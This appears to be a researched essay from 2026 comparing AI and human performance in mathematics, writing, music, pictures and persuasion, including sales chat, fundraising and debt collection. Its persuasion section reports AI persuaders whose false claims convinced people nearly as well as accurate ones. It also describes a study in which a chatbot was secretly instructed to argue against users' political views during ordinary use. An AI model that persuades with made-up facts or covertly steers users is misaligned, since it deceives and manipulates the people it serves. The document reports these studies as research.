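Mathematics is a better test of the objection, because nobody can look up the solution to an unsolved problem, and whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on the judges' taste. In May 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The conjecture had been open since 1946. In July an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 question about equations. Fortune (2026) reported that others had verified the result by the next morning.

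In October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 63 percent of these as full solutions and another 27 percent as solutions of special cases. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

A few famous cases could be unrepresentative, so *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months before early December 2026, during the wave of AI results. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and no earlier year had seen more than four. Mentions measure how much mathematicians discuss a problem, not how hard it is, but if many experts discuss a problem, someone has probably tried to solve it.

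These figures also count against a narrower version of the objection, that AI mainly finds counterexamples, which are single cases that break a general claim. A machine might find one by searching through possibilities without much insight. According to djbinder, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. The proportion in OpenAI's October release was similar, at 78 of 372.

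AI still fails at most open problems. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 to get its 372 results, a success rate of roughly 9 percent. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models a budget of $300 for each of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other models solved none. Human mathematicians had not solved any of them either, though Erdős died in 1996, so the result doesn't show that people outperform AI.

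The solutions do often recombine existing work. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes a comment by the mathematician Roman Sauer. A favourite trick of his is to replace one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. Sauer had used the trick in unexpected contexts himself, but he was stunned to find it, and two papers based on it, in OpenAI's "deeply creative solutions" to two problems that he thought could not be further apart. On this evidence, the objection is partly right about the method but wrong that it is a defect.

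The evidence that AI can transform a field is weaker. Jared Lichtman, an expert on one Erdős problem, said that GPT-5.4 Pro's proof of it belonged in "The Book", in which Erdős imagined God kept the most elegant proofs. Putera collected this and similar reactions on LessWrong, where a commenter pointed out that mathematicians also invent new definitions and concepts. Nicholas Williams, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, adds that they have to work out which conjectures are worth making.

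Choosing a good problem is difficult. Anyone can generate endless unsolved problems, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but Tao (2026) argues that hardly any of them would teach mathematicians anything. The AI systems of 2026 mostly worked on problems that people had already judged worth solving, so their results are better evidence of exploring and combining than of setting a new direction.

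People also disagree about what makes a proof valuable. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* that a proof becomes part of mathematics only when people have read, criticised and absorbed it. They call OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts industrial pollution because it uses up the limited attention people have for this work. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. If they are right, an unread proof is new but not yet valuable, and so not fully creative.

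Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, also wants to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, but he thinks the October papers contain clever new ideas that mathematicians could use once they understood them. The unit distance result supports him, because human researchers adapted its main technique within a week to disprove another major conjecture, as The Decoder reports. Absorbing hundreds of papers at once will take far longer, but that is because there are too few readers, which would also be a problem if people had written the papers.

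Mathematics has an advantage for AI that most creative work lacks, because a program can check whether a proof is correct but cannot reliably judge whether a joke is funny. The mathematical results alone would therefore fit Kai-Fu Lee's prediction that work without a clear right answer would stay with people. The blind ratings and the purchase survey are harder to reconcile with it, because AI also did better on those problems, which have no single right answer.

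Even if AI never transforms a field, that limit would protect few creative jobs. A designer working on a better laptop stand is combining and exploring ideas, and AI can already compete at both.

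## Writing, music and pictures judged without knowing the maker

Novelists, composers and illustrators need ideas, but they sell finished pages, songs and pictures. To compare people's finished work with AI's, researchers use blind judgments, in which people rate a work without knowing whether a person or a machine made it. People tend to mark a work down once they learn that a machine made it, so ratings without blinding would partly measure the judges' opinion of AI.

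### Imitating fifty authors

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports a contest between 28 writers from leading American graduate writing programmes and three language models released in 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro). The writers and models had to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, including Margaret Atwood, Salman Rushdie and Han Kang, in passages of 200 to 450 words. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports the same contest and adds interviews with the writers.

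The writers and the models received the same instructions, which contained 20 sample passages by an author, a description of the author's style, and a detailed summary of another of the author's passages. They had to write their own version of that passage. Three writers worked on each author, earning $75 a passage with no time limit. The researchers paired each of the 150 human passages with an AI passage on the same material.

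Judges read each pair and chose the better-written passage. In a separate comparison, they also saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to its style. The 28 writers were the expert judges, but never judged their own work. The lay judges were college-educated people in the United States and Britain, 516 in the first paper and 131 in the second.

The researchers then tried fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors as e-books and cut them into short passages. GPT-4o summarised every passage, and the researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the summaries back into the author's own words. They kept the passages used in the contest out of the training. Each fine-tuned copy wrote one passage, which was paired with each of three human imitations, making 90 pairs in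 total.

### How often readers chose the AI

The first paper reports its results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 75 percent chance means odds of 3. The odds ratio here is the odds that a reader picks the AI passage divided by the odds that the reader picks the human one. If readers pick the AI passage 75 percent of the time, the odds are 3 and 1/3, so the ratio is 9. A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio below 1 means readers preferred the human passage.

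When the models worked from the instructions alone, the experts preferred the human text on quality 73 percent of the time, choosing it about 2.8 times as often as the AI text. The odds ratios were 0.13 for quality and 0.16 for style, equivalent to nearly 8 and about 6 in favour of the human text. These ratios make the preference look larger than it was because, with only two options, the odds ratio is the square of how many times more often readers chose one than the other.

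The table converts all the odds ratios into percentages this way. The second paper counted each pair once, by majority vote of three experts or five lay judges.

| Judges and AI method | Chose AI for quality (single judgments) | Chose AI for quality (majority votes) | Chose AI for style (single judgments) | Chose AI for style (majority votes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, instructions only | 27% | 17% | 29% | 28% |
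| Lay readers, instructions only | 57% | 56% | 51% | 47% |
| Experts, after fine-tuning | 58% | 62% | 74% | 81% |
| Lay readers, after fine-tuning | 70% | 69% | 80% | 80% |

Lay readers already tended to prefer the AI's writing before any fine-tuning. By majority vote, the experts preferred the human text in 82.7 percent of pairs before fine-tuning and the AI text in 62.2 percent after it. Majority votes exaggerate individual judges' preferences. If three judges each independently had a 73 percent chance of choosing the human text, the majority would choose it about 82 percent of the time.

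The second paper should not count as independent confirmation of the first. Both describe 28 writers, the same numbers of pairs and the same levels of agreement among the experts, so they are almost certainly two analyses of one set of expert judgments. The experts' preference for fine-tuned AI on quality is modest. In the first paper, the 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio is 1.16 to 3.02, which means the experts chose the AI passage about 52 to 63 percent of the time. That result is based on only 30 AI passages, one per author, although when the researchers pooled all the readers, they preferred the AI on quality more than half the time for 28 of the 30 authors.

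Fine-tuning seems to have worked by removing habits that irritated the experts. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97 percent of the passages written from instructions alone, but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, experts tended to dislike the passages that Pangram rated most machine-like. Clichés and two other features of style explained about a quarter of this link, so the experts must have disliked other things too. *Fabula* (2026), a paper on a writing assistant developed with writers, lists further complaints from earlier research, including repetition, missing subtext and predictable endings with a moral.

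Fine-tuning a model to imitate an author and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. The writers in the study would earn about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. But someone would still have to plan the book, guide the model through it and edit the raw text, and Chakrabarty and colleagues did not price that work.

### What the writers said when told

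A few weeks later, Chakrabarty interviewed 21 of the 28 writers and told them who had written what. Each writer saw ten pairs in which a judge had preferred the AI's passage to the writer's own, and five in which the writer had preferred the AI's passage to a colleague's. They saw no pairs in which the human passage had won, so their reactions were only to cases where the AI had won.

Many were upset. One was "pretty horrified" not to have recognised the AI writing. Another, who had felt confident about imitating Roxane Gay, began to doubt their command of language. A third, who had often heard that AI only recycled clichés, was surprised to find it, at least line by line, "a competent writer who is sometimes kind of funny and understands irony".

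Some reconsidered how they had judged. One worried that they had rewarded readability and so chosen "the easier as opposed to the more unique". Others no longer placed the value of writing in the finished text. One described writing as a way of seeing and thinking that is lost when a machine produces the text. This resembles Nick Cave's point about what songwriters learn from their own songs. Blind tests can't refute this view because they judge only the finished text.

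The writers also criticised their own training. One saw no difference between the sameness of AI prose and the "homogenizing impulse" of American writing programmes. If that is right, graduates of these programmes may be easier to imitate than writers who learned elsewhere.

### Why readers disagree

Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that lay judges in the contest praised writing that flowed well and was easy to follow, while experts wrote longer explanations about the narrator's voice, the imagery and how both served the meaning. One lay judge asked why the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were so unbearably long. Very long sentences are part of Wallace's style, so a closer imitation could lose that reader's vote.

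In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) looked for such differences in five earlier datasets covering 101 readers and 1,471 stories. They measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, vocabulary, range of topics and changes in mood. For each reader, they trained a program to predict which of two stories the reader would prefer. They grouped the readers by the features that mattered most to the predictions.

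The program found two groups of readers without any information about their expertise. Surface-focused readers, who were mostly lay people, cared most about readability, rich vocabulary and elaborate sentences. Holistic readers, who were mostly experts, gave more weight to the range of themes, the rhythm, the variety of rhetorical devices and shifts of feeling. Writing students fell into both groups.

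The share of comparisons in which readers preferred the AI varied enormously between datasets. The table shows four of the five.

| Human writers | AI system | Readers | Preferred AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary writers of film synopses | A small fine-tuned model | Business students | 58% |
| Writing students | Twelve language models | Literature students | 23% |
| The novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | Literary experts | 13% |
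| Authors published in *The New Yorker* | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | Critics and writers | 2% |

The readers became more expert from row to row, but the human writers and the AI systems also changed, so these figures don't isolate how much of the variation came from the readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues provide cleaner evidence because their experts and lay readers judged the same pairs of passages. When the AI worked from instructions alone, experts chose its passages for quality 27 percent of the time and lay readers 57 percent, so the type of reader alone made a large difference.

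Lay readers also disagreed with one another. Kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. On quality, the experts' kappa was 0.41 before fine-tuning and 0.67 after it, but the lay readers' was only 0.08 before and 0.12 after. The lay readers probably shared a mild preference for the AI's prose and otherwise followed their own tastes. Pure guessing would also give a kappa near 0, but then they would have chosen the AI half the time, not 70 percent.

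### Music

*Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (Grötschla, Solak and colleagues, 2025) is the best blind comparison of musical preference. The researchers took human recordings from Jamendo, a site for freely licensed music, and gave 12 AI systems each track's tags, such as genre, instrument and mood, as instructions. In 7,800 comparisons, more than 2,500 people aged 18 to 34 heard two clips with the same tags and said which they preferred. Another 7,800 comparisons tested how well clips matched their tags.

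The researchers ranked the systems by Elo ratings, in which a win counts for more against a stronger opponent. Two versions of the commercial system Suno and one version of its rival Udio ranked above the human recordings, with the newer Suno version well ahead. These systems date from the first half of 2024, and newer versions generally beat older ones, so the result probably understates what AI can now do.

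But the clips lasted only ten seconds and contained no singing, so listeners could not judge whether a melody developed or a chorus was worth waiting for. For longer tracks, including the human ones, the researchers used the segment with the highest average energy. Jamendo's musicians are also a more modest benchmark than the artists on a hit playlist. The human clips appeared in 1,200 of the preference comparisons, but only 100 of these were against any one AI system.

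Listeners may recognise AI songs by the singing. In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) played listeners pairs containing one human song and one that a user had made with Suno, and asked them to identify the AI song. Listeners did better when the two songs were similar, and they mostly explained their answers by mentioning the vocals and technical details. The study tested recognition, though, and a listener may recognise an AI song and still like it. On this evidence, AI can compete with ordinary musicians at background music for a video or a shop, where nobody sings and few people listen for long, but the case that it can compete at whole songs is weaker.

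### Pictures

In autumn 2024 the blog *Astral Codex Ten* showed its readers 50 pictures and asked which ones a person had made. The set mixed 26 AI images with 24 admired pictures by people, the oldest painted on panels in the 1400s and the newest drawn digitally. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed the answers of all 11,123 participants, who got 60.6 percent right on average, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected from guessing.

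Participants also named their favourite picture, and 55.6 percent of those included in the analysis chose an AI image. This is only slightly more than random choice would produce, since 52 percent of the pictures were AI images. Six of the ten most popular pictures were AI images, including the winner, a café scene. Even among the people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47 percent picked an AI image, and 80 percent of those who did believed a person had made it.

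Favourites are an imperfect measure of quality, because participants chose them after guessing who had made each picture. Participants were 22 percentage points more likely to think a human had made a picture if it was their favourite. They may have guessed that the artist was human because they liked the picture, or they may have liked it more because they thought the artist was human. In the second case, their guesses would have affected a test that was meant to be blind.

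The AI images were also far from typical. People who make AI art submitted them, and the organiser rejected any with obvious faults such as malformed hands. The test therefore compared good human pictures with AI images that people had prompted, selected and checked. This human work does little to protect illustrators' jobs, since one person choosing among hundreds of generated images may replace several who draw.

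A smaller experiment shows how much the choice of pictures can affect the result. In *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025), people rated two AI paintings and two human ones on a five-point scale. The averages were close, at 3.3 for AI and 3.2 for people. But in one pair the AI painting won by 3.9 to 2.7, and in the other the human painting won by 3.4 to 3.0. If the researchers had used only one pair, they could have reported a clear preference for either AI or human art, depending on the pair. The blog's use of 50 pictures reduces this problem but does not remove it.

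### Imitation, length and training data

One objection to the writing contest is that imitating a known style is easier than creating one. Moshfegh had to develop her style before anyone could copy it. In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (2024), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang argues more generally that a novel or painting comes from choices that are fundamentally alien to AI. In the contest, the imitated authors had already made many of these choices.

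An essay published by the Booker Prizes replies that originality in fiction also comes from combining what already exists. It imagines asking a future chatbot for a novel about a terrorist in 1968 Chicago that blends Hilary Mantel, Cormac McCarthy and Dostoevsky. Human writers also begin by imitating. Chakrabarty and Dhillon mention the novelist Benjamin Nugent, who spent much of his twenties trying to write like George Saunders. The reply shows how AI could develop a new style, but not that it has done so, and the contest did not require one. However, most paid writing does not require a new style either. A ghostwriter, or someone writing the twelfth book in a romance series, has to match an existing one.

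Another objection is that results for short passages may not hold for novels. FlowingData (2026), a website about data and design, made this point about a *New York Times* quiz that asked readers to choose between short human and AI passages. Such passages need no sustained coherence, and longer ones would probably favour people, at least for now. The contest by Chakrabarty and colleagues was also limited because its instructions supplied the events, so contestants did not have to invent a plot, plan a character's development or decide what to leave out.

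AI's plots do differ from people's. *StoryScope* (2026) compared stories that people and five language models wrote from the same 10,272 prompts. After the researchers removed differences in surface style, its classifiers could still tell the human stories from the AI ones by narrative choices alone. This doesn't show that the AI stories are worse.

Chakrabarty and colleagues accept that the models they tested could not write a coherent novel unaided, but say this is only a matter of time. They add that novelists also work piece by piece, and that a person can already assemble a book from AI passages. *Shy Girl*, a horror novel, may be an example. Its publisher, Hachette, withdrew it in March 2026 after a check flagged it as about 78 percent AI-generated. If the check was right, a major publisher had accepted a mostly AI-written novel. But such checks can be wrong, and even a correct one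 would not show how much a person had shaped the story.

Researchers at Villanova University gave 1,682 readers three complete short stories by people and three AI versions of the same stories, according to the Chinese newspaper 新京报 (*国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎*, 2026). *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports that readers struggled to tell them apart and often rated the AI versions higher. This weakens the argument that AI succeeds only in fragments. But the AI again started from something a person had invented, and three stories are a small sample of fiction.

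The comparison may also seem unfair because the models learned from the writers they were imitating. The human contestants received 20 sample passages, although many were already familiar with the authors. Each fine-tuned model trained on an author's complete works, on average 583 times as much text as the instructions contained. The researchers found no verbatim borrowing from the training books and little overlap with the original passages, so the models did not simply copy.

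Chakrabarty and Dhillon think the usual reply, that people learn from books too, misses the difference in scale. Fine-tuning a model on 20 novels takes three or four hours, and the model can then imitate an author on demand. This is a serious argument about copyright and whether authors deserve payment, but it doesn't show that the writing is worse. Training on authors' books also adds to the threat to their incomes, because a cheap competitor can learn to imitate a distinctive style that took years to develop. AI's reliance on human writing would protect authors only if the law let them refuse or charge for the use of their books, or if readers kept wanting styles that nobody has written in yet.

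### Average, expert and great work

The premise that AI's creative output equals or beats people's is best supported for short pieces of average quality. Even the small model's film synopses won slightly more than half of their comparisons with those by ordinary writers, though the model was far weaker than today's chatbots. In the *New York Times* quiz, which Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, 54 percent of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages. The human passages were meant to be strong writing, but an AI had selected them before writing its own versions, and the blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) complains that some were not especially good. The quiz is therefore weak evidence about literature at its best, but it fits the other evidence that ordinary readers can enjoy a page no person wrote.

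Whether AI can match expert writers depends on how people use the model and who judges the result. Several of the 28 writers have since won prestigious fellowships or signed contracts with major publishers. Expert judges clearly preferred their work to that of a model working from instructions. When the model had been trained on the books of the author being imitated, the judges preferred its work narrowly on quality and strongly on style. The writers may not have been at their best, since they were writing in somebody else's voice for $75, and one told the interviewer that the task had felt partly like paid labour. But the models dated from 2024, and newer ones might do better. At most, the results show that AI can match or beat promising professionals at short passages in an established style.

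The contest compared AI imitations of authors such as Junot Díaz with imitations by writing students, so it shows much less about the greatest work than some accounts suggest. The researchers left out the original passages because judges might have recognised them or found them online. Literary Hub's *Vauhini Vara and Karan Mahajan*, which introduces a conversation between two novelists, wrongly says that the students preferred the AI imitations to the writers themselves.

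An older experiment did use famous originals. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery gave readers five poems by poets including Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson and Eliot, and five that ChatGPT 3.5 had written in the styles of other poets. Readers rated the AI poems higher, and a reanalysis of the data by Chen and colleagues confirmed this. But these were general readers, and a poem by Chaucer or Eliot can be hard to follow on a first reading. If they preferred writing that was easy to understand, as the lay judges of prose did, that may explain most of the result.

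Literary experts who compared AI stories with Pron's or with stories from *The New Yorker* overwhelmingly preferred the human ones. That is the best evidence that AI falls short of leading authors, but the AI stories came from GPT-4 and older models without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning alone reversed the experts' verdict on the student writers, so these results are weak evidence of how the models of late 2026 would compare with Pron.

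## Persuasion

Persuasion is easier to measure than the quality of a story, because researchers can check whether people changed their minds or paid. They often ask participants to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. A control group talks about something unrelated. If both groups start at an average of 40, and the group that heard arguments ends at 52 while the control group ends at 42, the persuasive effect is 10 points.

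### Experts against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used this measure to compare leading AI models with competitive debaters and professional canvassers. Its four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals with a person or an AI model, typically for 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to.

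To find people who could win, the researchers held a three-week elimination tournament with 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the best tenth. They also recruited debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions, and let them choose which positions to argue. Every group except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

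| Human persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour and about £8 a conversation | 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour and about £8.50 a conversation | 8 paid hours, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
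| 43 of these debaters after coaching | £30 an hour and about £10 a conversation | 16 paid hours in total, 25 practice conversations | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI moved people by about 13 or 14 points each time (the sum of the last two columns). The coaching let debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. An analysis that treated both experiments the same way found that the debaters' deficit shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1, but they themselves improved by only about 1 point, which could be chance.

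Even the most persuasive people seem to have been less persuasive than AI. In the first two experiments, the best individual, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to people.

Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and people's from 7.3 to 0.4. The decline matters more to a campaign that wants votes next year than to a seller or fundraiser who takes payment at the end of the conversation.

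### Raising money

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. They again earned £140 an hour. They competed against Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model instructed to explain what individual donations achieve.

Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per participant and AI raised them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The ratio is imprecise, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been as low as 1.5 pence or as high as 11.6. The 14.7 pence gap is more certain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 11.3 to 18.1.

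The canvassers were experts in the cause but probably not in persuading people by typing, since canvassers usually work face to face. The sums were also tiny, and someone who gives away 40 pence of an unexpected bonus might still refuse to set up a monthly payment. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on what they gave.

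### More words or better ones

The AI replied with an average of 294 words in less than a second, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words in 95 seconds. At that pace, a debater would need nearly nine minutes to write a reply as long as the AI's.

To find out how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of about 50 words and delayed each one by about a minute and a half. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval of 1.7 points either way.

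The researchers think the cause is the number of checkable factual claims. AI made about 37 per conversation at full speed and 12 under the limits. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. This is a correlation, because the researchers did not vary the number of claims on its own. But it fits the experiment with the limits, in which participants' ratings fell most for the strength of the arguments and how much they had learned.

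False claims could persuade people too. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up. A charity or shop that used such a system would have to check the system's claims itself, because donors or customers would rarely notice false ones.

An emotional approach to persuasion mattered less than forecasters in the 2010s might have expected. In 71 percent of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the other human ones, and AI outperformed them by 6.0 points. Persuaders chose their own approach, so those who told stories may have had fewer facts to offer. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that warmth makes up for a lack of information, at least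 between strangers typing to each other.

The tie suggests that, message for message, AI was about as good as coached debaters who were among the world's best. It may have been slightly worse, because its conversations averaged 6.4 exchanges and theirs 4.7, so it needed more text to get the same effect. This is still remarkable skill, since random laypeople, who could also take their time, had about half as much effect as the coached debaters. AI's lead over the debaters was in speed and volume, because it did expert work much faster.

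A small test in *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AI's individual arguments can be better too. Five experienced debate coaches rated three arguments by the system and three by people, without knowing which were which. The system's arguments averaged 4.3 out of 5 for quality, and the people's averaged 3.7. Six arguments are very few, and the system drew on more than 3 million pieces of evidence that human debaters had collected. It also won 17 of 20 simulated debates, but another AI judged them.

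An employer may not care whether the AI's advantage comes from skill. A charity needs donations, and a donation made after reading 37 facts is worth as much as one made after a moving story. The source of the advantage matters mainly because the advantage could disappear in other conditions. For example, the experiments stopped people from pasting in text. A human fundraiser with a file of prepared answers, or with an AI drafting them, could reply much faster. But that fundraiser could also handle several donors at once, so the charity might need fewer fundraisers.

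### Getting people to listen

The participants in these experiments had agreed to a conversation and earned about £12 an hour for it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Other users had an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, and some of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

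The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which could be chance, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. These figures are percentages of people who would vote for the payment, so they are not comparable with Hackenburg and colleagues' results, which are points on a scale of agreement. On a fuller measure of attitudes, the covert effect was just large enough to detect and about a tenth the size of the open one (0.034 standard deviations against 0.36).

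The main obstacle was that the chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4 percent of conversations, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings, and 40 percent of users never saw it mentioned. Those who did changed their views only slightly more. In a typical conversation where the subject arose, the chatbot spent about 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation, so the weak result fits the idea that AI persuades by saying a lot. Users also became less willing to recommend the chatbot, which would worry a company that tried this on its customers.

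Salespeople and fundraisers rarely need to hide what they want, so the covert result is weak evidence about whether AI could do their jobs. The comparison does show that much of their work is getting a conversation started. In the 2026 Wisconsin Supreme Court election, a political group hired the company Convos to text more than a million voters. According to Deseret News, this led to more than 10,000 AI conversations in under three weeks, or about one for every hundred voters. That rate would be very low for a person going door to door, but a machine can hold thousands of conversations at once.

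The AI also has to be trying to persuade. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed it first with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. People found the AI's advice much more convincing than the other participant's, but the average amount they gave the charity was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no discussion. The differences were small enough to be due to chance. The researchers had told the AI to advise, and it mostly approved of what people already planned to do. High ratings for an AI adviser are therefore poor evidence that it could raise money.

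### Sales by text and by phone

Online shops already sell through text chat, so the results on typed persuasion should apply to them most directly. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026), the largest field trial, covers 100 websites and 14.8 million visitors between May and September 2026. It tested Javo, a model fine-tuned on 4.6 million commercial conversations. Twenty of the sites also had human sales associates, 59 in all, and randomly assigned visitors to Javo or an associate.

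| Measure | Javo | Human associates |
|---|---|---|
| Chatting visitors who bought, booked or became a lead | 11.26% | 11.20% |
| Satisfaction (out of 5) | 4.42 | 4.43 |
| Cost per conversation | $0.06 | $3.40 |

Javo did as well as the associates even though visitors knew it was an AI. At these rates, a successful outcome costs about 53 cents in chat with Javo and about $30 with a person. A shop could therefore save money by replacing its associates with an AI that sells no better than they do, so the second premise, that AI persuades better than people do, is stronger than it needs to be.

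Benjamin Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo, and nobody independent has reviewed the trial. Many of the sites came through his business contacts. Visitors also chose whether to open the chat, so those who talked to Javo may have differed from those who talked to a person. The paper gives two different thresholds for counting the result as a tie, though the result meets both. These are reasons not to rely on the exact figures, but the tie is plausible because other researchers have found AI to be at least as persuasive as people in text.

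Javo's training seems to have helped it sell. Among visitors who chatted, Javo made about 22 percent more sales than GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model with the same tools and similar instructions. GPT-5.2 asked about the customer's needs less often and was less likely to suggest a next step, such as putting the item in the basket. A company that adds a general chatbot to its website may not get the same results.

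Not every employer wants fewer salespeople. In *My industry wants you to gut your sales team*, a commentary for Fortune, Bennaceur (2026) reports that one customer plans to double its sales team. This is a single case from somebody who sells to such teams, but hiring more salespeople makes economic sense if AI finds more potential buyers than the existing staff can talk to.

People should compete better with AI when speaking than when typing. They talk at roughly 150 words a minute, so a salesperson can say 294 words in about two minutes, and an AI voice can't go much faster without losing the listener. If AI persuades better because it produces more words, most of its lead should disappear on the phone. People and AI would then be about equally persuasive, unless a human voice or presence adds something. Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent research in which political messages persuaded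 only slightly better on video than in text, and in which skilled listening during video calls did not help.

Direct tests of AI voices are small or old. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) found that AI could change people's minds by voice, but it had only 24 participants in the audio test and did not compare AI with human speakers. In *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025), seven evaluators scored recorded sales calls without knowing which ones AI had made. AI was as good as people at introducing itself and explaining the product. It was worse at answering objections and closing the sale, though a revised version made up much of the difference. Frey and Osborne may have been right to put telemarketers at the top of their list of jobs at risk of automation.

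The clearest case of AI persuading less well than people comes from debt collection. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms*, studied a Chinese lender that left overdue loans of up to 300 yuan (about $42) to AI callers and passed larger ones to people within six days. The researchers compared loans just below and just above the limit, which should otherwise be almost identical. After a month, the share of the overdue amount recovered was 9 percentage points lower for the loans left to AI, and after a year it was still about 5 points lower.

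In a separate randomised experiment, borrowers were less likely to promise payment to an AI caller than to a human, and less likely to keep a promise made to the AI. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less ashamed of breaking a promise to a machine. The system's biggest improvement came in 2021, before ChatGPT, so its successors may be much more fluent. But fluency might not help if people feel no obligation to a machine.

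### Fundraising and campaigning in practice

Outside experiments, donations raised by AI are growing quickly from a low base. The company Givzey sells "virtual engagement officers", which email and text donors and send them videos of an avatar. The first gift they raised, in October 2024, was $100 for the College of Charleston. Givzey (2026) put the total at more than $10 million by March 2026, including one gift of $100,000.

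The NonProfit Times' *Autonomous AI Fundraisers Already Raising Millions* gives earlier figures from the company. About 150 of its AI fundraisers had raised over $4 million in a year from more than 25,000 gifts. The gifts were mostly small, averaging about $160, and each AI fundraiser raised about $27,000, which would not cover a person's salary. Some of the donors would have given anyway, and there is no comparison group to show how many.

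These systems may therefore be doing work that nobody did before. CASE's *The New Era of Donor Engagement* (2026), a conference listing for university fundraisers, says that more than 95 percent of donors in higher education have no fundraiser assigned to them. They get only direct mail and mass marketing. Human fundraisers concentrate on the rest, who presumably give the most. As long as AI handles only small donors, it supplements fundraisers' work without replacing it, although the $100,000 gift suggests that AI could take on larger donors too.

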